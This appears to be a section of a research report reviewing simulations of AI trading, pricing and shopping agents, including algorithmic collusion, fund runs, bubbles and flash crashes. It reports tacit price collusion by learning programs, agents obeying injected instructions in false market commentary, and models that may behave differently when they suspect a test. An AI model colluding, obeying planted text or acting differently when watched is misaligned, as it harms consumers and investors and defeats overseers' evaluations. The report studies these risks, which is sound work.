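**Length of training.** Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second, that would be about eight months to 1,600 years, so firms would have to train such programs mostly in simulators, against imitation rivals. Two programs trained in separate simulators would not have adapted to each other, and one might not respond to a punishment the other had learned. The experiments show that programs can learn to collude when they train together, which is easier than colluding after training separately.

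With little noise, the score ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 as the researchers varied α and how quickly exploration faded. With a lot of noise, it was between 0.5 and 0.9 for most settings, but only 0.1 to 0.2 when α was very small. Traders with a small α average over more rounds, so one unlucky trade does less harm.

Better learning therefore removes much of the "stupidity", and firms have a reason to want it. In the noisy market, a program with an α of 0.001 scored 1.2 against a rival with an α of 0.1, which scored 0.1. When both used 0.1, each scored 0.8. When both used 0.001, each scored 0.2. Each firm does better with the smaller α whatever its rival uses, but when both use it, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and his co-authors expect collusion to survive this, because programs that could choose their own α settled on large ones. Engineers at rival firms seem less likely to settle for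 a large α, because they are paid to find a better method than the competition.

**The learning rule.** A Q-learner learns only about the action it took. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, compared Q-learners with programs that also calculated what each alternative would have earned. When the programs were set to maximize only current profit, Q-learners could end up charging close to a monopoly price, while the programs that calculated the alternatives charged a competitive one. Dou and colleagues object that this calculation requires a precise model of the market. A trading firm with detailed records could probably approximate it, and that might be enough to produce competitive prices.

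**Number of traders.** Most of the trading experiments have two programs, and the largest have nine. With little noise, the score fell once there were four or more programs, and prices became more accurate as programs were added. A real market would also have informed traders outside the group. In the table above, a newcomer could buy at the cartel's price, which is still 50 cents too low, and this would make restraint less profitable for everyone else.

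The programs in these experiments trade forever, so there is always a next round in which to punish a rival that stops cooperating. But many real programs have a fixed amount to sell by a deadline. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies deep learning programs that sell the same asset, points out that the deadline and the shrinking amount left to sell change both the incentive to stop cooperating and the effect of a rival's response.

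Goldstein acknowledges that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. The American exchange Nasdaq has a type of order that uses reinforcement learning, but only to adjust how long the order waits before it can trade. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that firms in electricity markets are increasingly experimenting with programs that learn how to bid. Neither example involves a program that chooses its whole trading strategy by trial and error against rivals doing the same. Goldstein argues that laboratory results on AI carry over unusually well to real markets, because a program behaves the same in both settings. But the results would apply only if firms use similar programs and those programs learn the same behavior in the simulated market as in the real one.

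### Runs on a sound fund

Learners that drop risky actions after bad luck can also cause a run, in which investors pull their money out because others are doing so. In *Ex Machina* (2025), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to cash in their shares now or wait. Cashing in pays $1. Because the fund sells in a hurry, it has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise each dollar, and the investors who wait bear the cost.

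Waiting pays more when the fund's investments are strong, which the researchers measure on a scale from 0 to 1. If *W* investors cash in, each one who waits receives

2 × strength × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

At a strength of 0.6, waiting pays $1.20 if nobody cashes in but only 79 cents if the other 29 do, so it is stable either for everyone to wait or for everyone to cash in. Cashing in is better below 0.5 and waiting is better above about 0.77, whatever the others do.

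The researchers gave each of the 30 decisions to a Q-learner with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and trained the group for 500,000 rounds. The programs coordinated perfectly, all leaving when the strength was below about 0.56 and all waiting when it was above. That threshold is where waiting becomes the better choice for someone who expects each of the others to be equally likely to wait or leave.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund now either paid out in full, with a probability equal to its strength, or paid nothing. The average payment was unchanged, so in theory the traders' behavior should not change. But the Q-learners now left even at strengths as high as 0.8, where waiting is better on average whatever the others do.

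This happens because a run of defaults can push the table's entry for waiting below $1, the certain payoff from leaving. At a strength of 0.8, with everyone waiting, the entry is about $1.60. Each default multiplies it by 0.9, so four in a row would lower it to $1.05 and a fifth to 94 cents. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but a program encounters each strength about 20,000 times in training. Once the entry falls below $1, the program leaves every time and almost never learns that waiting would have paid more. Each departure also makes waiting less valuable for the remaining investors. If the other 29 have left, waiting is worth about $1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to drive out the last investor.

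Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. Dou and his co-authors found the same flaw in their noisy market, where it raised the programs' profits, but here it lowers them. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call the outcome with higher profits "win-win" for the programs and the one with lower profits "lose-lose".

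The size of the rare loss strongly affects whether the programs withdraw. When a default paid 75 cents instead of nothing, with the average payment unchanged, they stopped withdrawing from funds strong enough to survive a full run. When the fund could run out of money while paying those who left, they withdrew even from funds with a strength of about 0.9. A smaller α delayed the run, but Anand and colleagues think it would come eventually.

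The design makes the run more likely than it would be in practice because a program that has left learns nothing about the fund. A real investor who had sold would still hear whether the fund paid out, and a learner that used this information would keep correcting its estimate of the return from waiting. The danger is greater where it is hard to observe what would have happened otherwise, such as how prices would have moved if a large seller had held on.

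### Language models in the same fund

Anand and colleagues also gave the 30 decisions to a language model, DeepSeek's R1, without any practice rounds. They simulated each investor with a separate request that contained the same description of the fund, including the payment formula. Default risk made almost no difference. The model calculated average payments, and its reasoning included the correct break-even points. For example, at a strength of 0.6, waiting is no longer worthwhile once 20 others leave.

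At strengths between 0.5 and 0.77, copies of the model disagreed even with identical instructions and the model's randomness set to zero. Copies that expected everyone to wait chose to wait, while those that expected a run, thought the odds were even, or prepared for the worst chose to leave. In theory, either outcome is possible at these strengths, and the description gave the model no reason to prefer one.

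The disagreement went away when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength instead of the exact figure. An investor can use its own estimate to infer roughly what the others' estimates are, and can then reason that the others will leave if their estimates fall below some cutoff. Only with a cutoff of about 0.57 would an investor whose estimate equals the cutoff find leaving and waiting equally good. At a true strength of 0.55, all 30 copies reasoned this way, and 16 left while 14 waited because their estimates differed.

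Private estimates did little to help the Q-learners. When funds carried default risk, the Q-learners withdrew from nearly all of them even with the estimates. Without default risk, their behaviour stayed close to what theory predicts when the estimates were accurate, but they withdrew more often when the estimates were less accurate.

Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that language models are the safer choice if the main goal is financial stability. In this game they were, but the game suits them because economists have written a great deal about it, and some copies named the textbook theory in their reasoning. The wording also affected the results, as the model chose the equivalent of leaving less often when the researchers removed all mention of a fund and called the choices Action A and Action B. They also tried a plain story without formulas, which gave similar results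 to the original description, but not in the version with private estimates, where the model had done best.

When the copies disagreed, the outcome was harder to predict but milder than a full run. At a strength of 0.6, investors who wait still receive about $1.13 if ten others leave. The copies decided only once, without seeing what the others did. Investors in a real fund would hear that money was leaving, and copies that had been waiting might then all leave at once.

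## Experiments with language-model traders

Unlike the copies of R1 in the mutual-fund experiment, traders in a market see a new price after every round of orders and respond to it, so mistakes can build on each other. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies related to language models as traders, and in 80 of them a system issued its own trades. Researchers can test such a system by replaying old prices to see whether it would have made money, but its orders can't change those prices. To study market stability, they need a simulated market in which orders move the price.

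### From a prompt to a price

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market with an order book, where eight agents trade one stock. OpenAI's GPT-4o makes all their decisions. Each agent starts with $1 million and 10,000 shares. Every round, a share pays a dividend of either $0.40 or $2.40 with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. The average dividend is $1.40, so the fundamental value is $1.40/0.05 = $28.

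One agent's turn in the fourth round goes like this:

1. A standing instruction gives the agent its role: "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies."
2. A second message describes the market. The last price was $29, the best bid is for 1,900 shares at $28, and the best offer is for 4,400 shares at $29. The message also lists the agent's cash and shares, recent prices and the odds of each dividend, but leaves out the fundamental value.
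3. GPT-4o fills in a form. It calculates a value of $28, predicts that the price will stay at $29, and enters an order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or more.
4. Software checks that the agent owns the shares. It takes the agents' replies in random order, matches buyers with sellers, and leaves unfilled orders in the book.
5. The price of the latest trade goes into the next round's message.

The order in step 3 is odd because the agent expected the price to stay at $29, where other sellers were already offering 4,400 shares, so by its own forecast nobody would pay $29.50. The form guarantees that the software can read an order, but it doesn't prevent orders that make little sense.

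Changing a language-model trader's standing instruction changes how it trades. Value investors are instructed to buy undervalued assets and sell overvalued ones, and market makers to quote 1–3% either side of the current price. Lopez-Lira tested these roles by varying the price from a tenth of fundamental value to 3.5 times it, with everything else unchanged. Value investors bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. Momentum traders gave less weight to value.

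The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, unlike Kyle's insider and the Q-learners, whose goal was profit. In a market full of language-model traders like these, the mix of strategies would depend heavily on the instructions their owners give them.

In two of Lopez-Lira's experiments, the price started at twice the fundamental value ($56) or half of it ($14). From $14 it rose towards $28, but from $56 it stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. The mix of agents may explain this more than GPT-4o's own behavior does. Two of the eight agents were optimists, told to believe that the higher dividend had an 80–90% chance, which would make a share worth $40 to $44. There were no pessimists, and the rules barred agents from selling shares they didn't own.

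### Bubbles in a forecasting market

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 language models a task that economists had already given to people. Their team included Cars Hommes, who helped to devise both the original experiment, published in 2008, and the model of traders switching between value and trend. Six agents take part in each market, which lasts 50 periods. They don't place orders. Each one advises a pension fund by forecasting the price, and a formula turns the forecasts into a price:

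price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend in guilders, the old Dutch currency, and the 1.05 comes from the bank's 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If the forecasts average 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic forecasts largely come true. Agents earn points for accuracy, from 1,300 for a perfect forecast down to zero for one that misses by seven guilders or more.

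Agents forecast the next period's price before they know the current one, so they have to look two steps ahead from the last price they have seen. Under the price formula, if every agent adds the latest rise to the last known price once, the price swings around 60 and slowly settles. If every agent adds the rise twice, once for each step, the price keeps climbing. The only limit is a rule that rejects forecasts above 1,000, which caps the price at 1,003/1.05, or about 955. Agents learn about the rule when they break it.

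Saxena and his co-authors counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. These are some of their results, next to those of the six human groups from 2008:

| Forecasters | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
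| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five models produced bubbles, most of which grew faster and took longer to burst than the human ones. With three other models (GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini), prices stayed at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

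The models that produced bubbles mostly had middling scores on tests of mathematics and science. Weaker models didn't extrapolate strongly enough to start one, and the strongest worked out that the asset was worth 60. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. It produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in about half of 40 runs. Market stability can therefore fall as models get better at reasoning, then recover once they are much better.

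### When the models are mixed

Saxena and colleagues found that a market of identical agents usually ended the same way in every run, while mixing six different models made the outcome unpredictable. Only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own, yet bubbles formed in about half of 50 mixed-market runs that differed only in their random numbers. In six of those runs, the bubble came after 25 fairly calm periods.

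The bubbles could grow this large only because the careful models also began following the trend. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660, but it went well beyond that. To see how their forecasts changed, the researchers put each model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting 60, lost points as the price climbed, and switched to following the trend.

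GPT-5 Mini changed its forecasts gradually, blending its old forecast with the trend. It earned 320 points a period, less than the Qwen agents around it, and the bubbles grew more slowly than in a market of six Qwen agents. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points, against 388 for its Qwen rivals, and the bubbles rose and burst faster. Without anyone suggesting it, Gemini rode the trend for profit, as informed traders do in the theory of De Long and his co-authors.

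Forecasting 60 among five trend followers would have earned almost nothing, so the switch was reasonable for each agent. The switch also means that testing a model only against copies of itself can be misleading, since Gemini-3-Flash had a perfect record in that test.

### Bubbles in a market with orders

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), 20 agents place real orders with their own simulated money. Each starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trades for 20 periods after three practice rounds. A share pays 0.4 or 1.0 per period, cash earns 5%, and the market buys back every share for 14 at the end. The agents read in their prompt that a share is always worth exactly 14.

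Each period, an agent writes itself notes on its plans and lessons, forecasts prices, and submits orders. Software then picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want five shares at up to 16 and three more at up to 15, while sellers offer four at 13 or above and three more at 15 or above. At 15, buyers want eight shares and sellers offer seven, so seven trade. Only four would trade at 13 and five at 16, so the price is 15.

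The 14 models priced the share very differently. The typical gap between price and value was nearly 11 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on a share worth 14. It was about 5 for GPT-4o, below 2 for Grok 3, and close to zero for DeepSeek V3. For Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the Llama 3.1 model, it was only about 0.2. A safety result for one model may therefore be weak evidence about the next version.

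Ouyang and Sui compared their agents with published findings on people rather than running their own human experiments. The average price across all the models rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back, as prices do in human experiments. Like people, the agents were more likely to sell a share that had gained than one that had lost. They also expected trends to continue. A 10% rise in the latest period added four to six percentage points to the return they forecast over the next ten periods.

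The agents acted on their forecasts more closely than people do. Surveys find that human investors who expect high returns often don't get round to buying, but the agents had no such inertia. In terms of the feedback multiplier *k*, a belief in trends that leads to few orders among people could lead to many more among agents.

The researchers then added instructions to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged a particular habit of thought. Without these instructions, the average price was 16.96.

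| Habit | Average price when prompts encouraged it | Average price when prompts discouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Chasing price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

Adding a few sentences to the agents' instructions could almost triple the overpricing or remove most of it. Discouraging a habit made a statistically significant difference for fewer than half of the 20 habits tested. Encouraging a fear of losses brought the price closest to 14, but this market had no sudden shocks, and agents that fear losses may behave worse when prices fall. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions. They gave every agent the same instruction, whereas real customers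 write their own, and some want an agent that chases trends.

### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between different models' errors (*ρ* in the formula for correlated errors), which the experiments above did not measure. They gave seven models from several companies the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

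The researchers next worked out how strongly each model normally responds to a mispricing. For example, a model that buys 1.2 shares for every dollar the price is too low would be expected to buy 12 shares when the price is $10 too low. If it buys 15, they call the remaining three its non-corrective action. They calculated this remainder for every model and scenario, then checked whether the remainders of each pair of models rose and fell together.

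Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the more capable the two models were, the more their remainders matched. Average capability explained 48% of the differences between pairs when measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and 58% when measured by MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Whether the same company made both models had no clear effect. An investor who spreads money over agents from several leading companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

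The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the part that averaging over more models could not remove was 0.010, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.48. By the formula, averaging eight models would leave a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if their errors were independent.

The finding has several weaknesses:

- **Some of the remainder may be good judgement.** A model that buys extra shares because analysts are optimistic has a positive remainder even if the analysts are right. Capable models may agree partly because they read the same evidence sensibly.
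- **Averaging hides randomness.** A real agent answers once, not five times. Single answers contain more random variation, which would cancel out across many agents. The floor of 0.010 would stay the same, but it would be a smaller fraction of one agent's variance.
- **The 21 pairs overlap.** Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect many pairs. The evidence is thinner than 21 separate observations would be.

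The researchers don't know why capable models agree. The models may have learned the same patterns from similar training data, or companies may have fine-tuned them towards the answers people prefer. If fine-tuning is the cause, agreement among future models would be easier to reduce, because companies could change how they fine-tune a model more easily than they could find different data to train it on.

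### More agents, more accurate prices

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with noise traders. The fundamental value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after two thirds. Each agent sees recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value. The price changes by

δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / (number of traders),

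where δ sets how easily orders move the price. The researchers tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and used only one model in each run. They ran every setting five times with different random numbers.

As language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to fundamental value with all three models. The price rule explains why. Suppose each agent buys λ shares for every dollar of mispricing, and a fraction *s* of the traders are agents. Leaving out the noise, each round multiplies the gap by

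1 − s × δ × λ.

If δλ is 0.5 and the gap starts at $20, it is still almost $12 after five rounds when a fifth of the traders are agents, and about 60 cents when all of them are.

The same formula explains which model did best. Gemini bought about 1.5 shares per dollar of mispricing and left an average error of $1.33. Haiku bought 1.25 and left $1.69, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, bought 1.15 and left $2.10. Prices were more accurate when models bought more shares per dollar of mispricing, but if δλ were above 1, the price would overshoot the true value in each round, and above 2 the error would grow without limit.

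This is a fairly easy test of price discovery because the agents receive an estimate of the value and only have to trade on it. In a real market, somebody has to do the research first. The results still fit the earlier argument that only shared mistakes are a problem.

### False commentary

In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues showed every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions. The agents still tracked fundamental value better than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction, but volatility rose with their share of the market.

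In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the fundamental value jumped to $120, an agent that believed them would value the share at about $92 to $96, so with the price still near $100 it would sell when it should buy. As agents made up more of the market, the price moved further from fundamental value. When all the traders were agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price the right way.

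The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. Lopez-Lira's agents followed instructions that lost them money, so the agents here may have obeyed the commentary without believing it. The experiment can't distinguish obedience from belief. The effect on the market is the same either way, but the remedies differ. An agent that obeys text in its news feed needs a clearer distinction between information and instructions, while one that believes false claims needs better judgement or a second source.

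Other features of the design made the damage larger. The comments were unanimous, continued in every round and were never corrected. The only other traders placed random orders, so nobody was there to buy the underpriced shares. The result is also less certain because the researchers ran each setting only three times.

Each run again used copies of a single model, which leaves a gap in the paper's main argument. The evidence that capable models err together comes from separately questioning different models, while the evidence that shared errors damage a market comes from identical agents reading identical text. Nobody has yet shown in a market that replacing weaker models with stronger ones from several companies makes prices worse. Sonnet, the strongest model, had the largest errors in calm conditions and the fewest correct orders under false commentary, but three models are too few to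 establish a trend.

### A false report in a thinly traded share

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses a market that includes value traders, who buy when the price is too low. (This is Nitesh Saxena, not Maxime Saxena, the lead author of *Machine Spirits*.) Wang and Saxena first asked three models from 2026 what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. Given an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

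The models' responses to price changes varied much more. With no news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its holding was losing money. Models can therefore trade differently on an ordinary day and still trade the same way after a headline.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, decided once every four minutes, and bought or sold with the probabilities the researchers had measured. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as a flash crash if the price fell at least 5%. After a false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 150 in 30%, and 200 in 92%. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

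The average deepest fall with 400 agents shows how much depends on the model and the kind of shock:

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Large seller, no news | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Crash as large as that of 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The size of these falls can be estimated from the rates of buying and selling. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below value. The large seller in the second row sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second, so the price settles about 200/80 = $2.50 below value, which almost matches the table. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they sell 500 a second, enough for a fall of about $6. The simulated fall was larger, probably because each agent sells everything in one order, which makes the price jump,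 and because the model raises price impact when prices are volatile.

The crash in the last row deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four. The agents also overreacted to true news. When the company's value fell by 8%, they pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and the customers who owned the agents did worse than if they had kept their shares.

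In 300 runs with a false report, the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large shares never started, because the agents sold over four minutes and the pause compares the price with its average over the past five minutes. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall, with no decision from the model, cut the drop after the false report from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Automatic selling at a set loss made falls worse, turning 400 of 450 shocks into falls of more than half the price through the chain reaction of stop-loss orders described at the start of the report.

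A few hundred agents is far fewer than the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood reported by September 2026, but those accounts presumably hold many different shares, and a large company's shares trade far more heavily than the simulated one. The simulated agents also behave more alike than real customers' agents would, since they hold equal amounts of the same share. And they replay measured probabilities without calling the model again, so they can't notice during the crash that the report was false or that everyone else is selling.

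### Newer models and awareness of tests

Companies have since released more capable models than any used in these experiments. Lopez-Lira used GPT-4o, and the most capable model Ross and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the trends in the experiments continue, bubbles should become rarer because stronger models recognise fundamental value, as they did in the forecasting market, but a shared mistake should do more damage because the models are becoming more alike. Both could happen, which would make markets calmer on most days but more vulnerable to a convincing false story. The three models Wang and Saxena tested were among the newest in these studies, and all three sold on an unsourced report.

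A second limit is specific to language models. Goldstein had simpler learners in mind when he argued that laboratory results carry over to real markets. A Q-learner receives only a few numbers, so it can't tell a simulation from a real market if those numbers are the same. A language model reads a written description, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A model with this test awareness may act differently when the money is real.

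A related problem is that a model may already know the experiment, and the forecasting market provides some evidence on this. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from. Four of the 15 (o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash) named the 2008 paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash knew its main result. None knew how high the bubbles had gone. During the experiment, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which its instructions didn't contain.

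The researchers concluded that this knowledge did not drive their main results. That seems right for the smaller models, which produced bubbles without showing any sign of it. It is less certain for the three models that priced the asset correctly, because all three were among the five that knew something about the experiment. Knowledge alone doesn't explain their success, though, since o3 also recognised the paper and produced a bubble every time.

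Wang and Saxena found a clearer effect of memory when they showed the models the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the report as a known hoax. When the researchers replaced President Obama's name with his title, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look far more sceptical than it would be of a new hoax.

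None of these studies measured how a model's trading changes when it suspects a test. A model might trade more carefully if it takes the market for a graded test, or more boldly if it assumes nothing is at stake. Some of the experiments disclosed the setting in their instructions. Saxena's used the word "experiment", and Ouyang and Sui's described the market as simulated. The human subjects in 2008 also knew that they were in an experiment, but they earned real money for good forecasts.

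## AI buyers and sellers of everyday goods

Share traders can resell within a minute of buying, but people usually buy toothpaste or a year's electricity to use. Few shoppers buy more toothpaste because its price is rising, so the trend following behind many financial crashes is mostly missing from shops. Feedback loops can still form, because sellers' programs set prices based on each other's prices and shoppers' agents can all react to the same offer at once.

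### How much agents buy

By late 2026 many people used AI to help them choose products, but few let it buy for them. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that shoppers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, with people still making the purchase. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reported that agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders over the long weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, the busiest of the year for online shops.

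The sums were also small. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the weekend, compared with $40 billion in total payments a year earlier, or about one dollar in 2,000. The two shares measure different things, but by both, agents made up well below 0.1% of online shopping.

Growth has been fast, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous peak season, and 16 times as many as in the first week of September. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. The holiday season accounts for part of the rise since September, so it would be rash to project that rise forward.

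Low trust and limited access to retailers hold back purchases by AI agents. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Retailers disagree about admitting outside agents, and Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Agent purchases are also concentrated. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in Forter's data.

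Sellers started using AI earlier than buyers. In a 2026 update to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a finding that AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010.

### Two programs and a $23 million book

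Pricing programs can push prices far too high without any AI. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy of the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*, found two sellers on Amazon offering new copies for more than $1.7 million each. He recorded the prices as they rose and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, slightly undercutting it. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it needed a price high enough to cover that purchase.

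Each daily round multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

A book that started at $100 would cost $127 after one day, $1,078 after ten, and about $23 million after 52. In Eisen's records, the second seller's price rose from $2,198,177.95 on April 8 to $23,698,655.93 on April 18, a factor of 10.78, which is what ten rounds should produce. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the second seller's program lowered its price to $134.97.

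When two programs each set a price as a multiple of the other's, the product of the two multiples determines where prices go:

| First seller's multiple | Second seller's multiple | Product | A $100 price after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.2706 | 1.268 | about $125,000 |
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.990 | $74 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.960 | $30 |

If the product of the two sellers' price multipliers is above 1, the price rises faster and faster. If it is below 1, the price falls until something stops it. Neither Amazon seller's rule was unreasonable, and testing either program against a fixed rival price would have revealed no problem. The loop arose only when the programs interacted, as it did in 2010 between the fund company's selling program and the high-speed traders.

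The simplest protection is a price limit. Fish and colleagues point out that many commercial pricing tools let a seller set a minimum and a maximum price, and a maximum of $200 would have stopped the rise from $100 on the third day. A language model would probably also see that no textbook is worth $23 million, but some models in the forecasting market with Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 Mini pushed the price of an asset worth 60 above 900.

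### When every buyer switches at once

Shoppers' agents could also start a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes one in markets such as insurance and energy, where a few sellers offer much the same thing. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents move their customers to it. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price. The agents then all move to whichever seller is now cheapest, which raises its price in turn, and the customers keep switching.

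The size of the swings depends on how many customers move together. Suppose two electricity retailers share 1,000 customers. Each charges $100 a month when it has 500 of them, and adds $1 for every 50 customers above that, because it has to buy the extra power at a worse price. With fewer customers, it charges correspondingly less. Every month, some share of the dearer retailer's customers switch to the cheaper one, and both then adjust their prices. Once a small price cut has set this going, it settles into a regular swing:

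| Share of the dearer retailer's customers who switch each month | Customers at the fuller retailer | Its price | The other's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 526 | $100.53 | $99.47 |
| 50% | 667 | $103.33 | $96.67 |
| 90% | 909 | $108.18 | $91.82 |
| 100% | 1,000 | $110.00 | $90.00 |

Prices stay close to $100 when few customers bother to switch retailers. If every customer has an agent that switches at once, they all pay $110 every month, because the cheap retailer has become the expensive one by the time everyone arrives. Although each agent picks the lowest price on offer, its owner ends up worse off than if nobody had switched.

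Real contracts have notice periods and exit fees, and a retailer that had been through one cycle would be slower to raise its price in the next. Reid and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility and cite no case of it. How likely it is depends largely on whether shopping agents act on small price differences.

### What shopping agents pick

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test AI shopping agents. The agent sees a page of eight products from real Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four, and has to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

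When products differed only in price, the agents usually chose the cheapest one. GPT-4.1 missed a listing that was only slightly cheaper about 9% of the time. Older models did worse. GPT-4o missed a 1% discount in more than a quarter of tests, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63%. Among the models tested, newer ones were therefore more likely to move together after a small price cut, and the 90% row above is plausible for goods as uniform as electricity.

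When the products differed, price mattered much less. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent picks 10% of the time. The last row follows from the researchers' estimates of how sensitive each model is to price.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Its average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
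| The shop labels it "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Its price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

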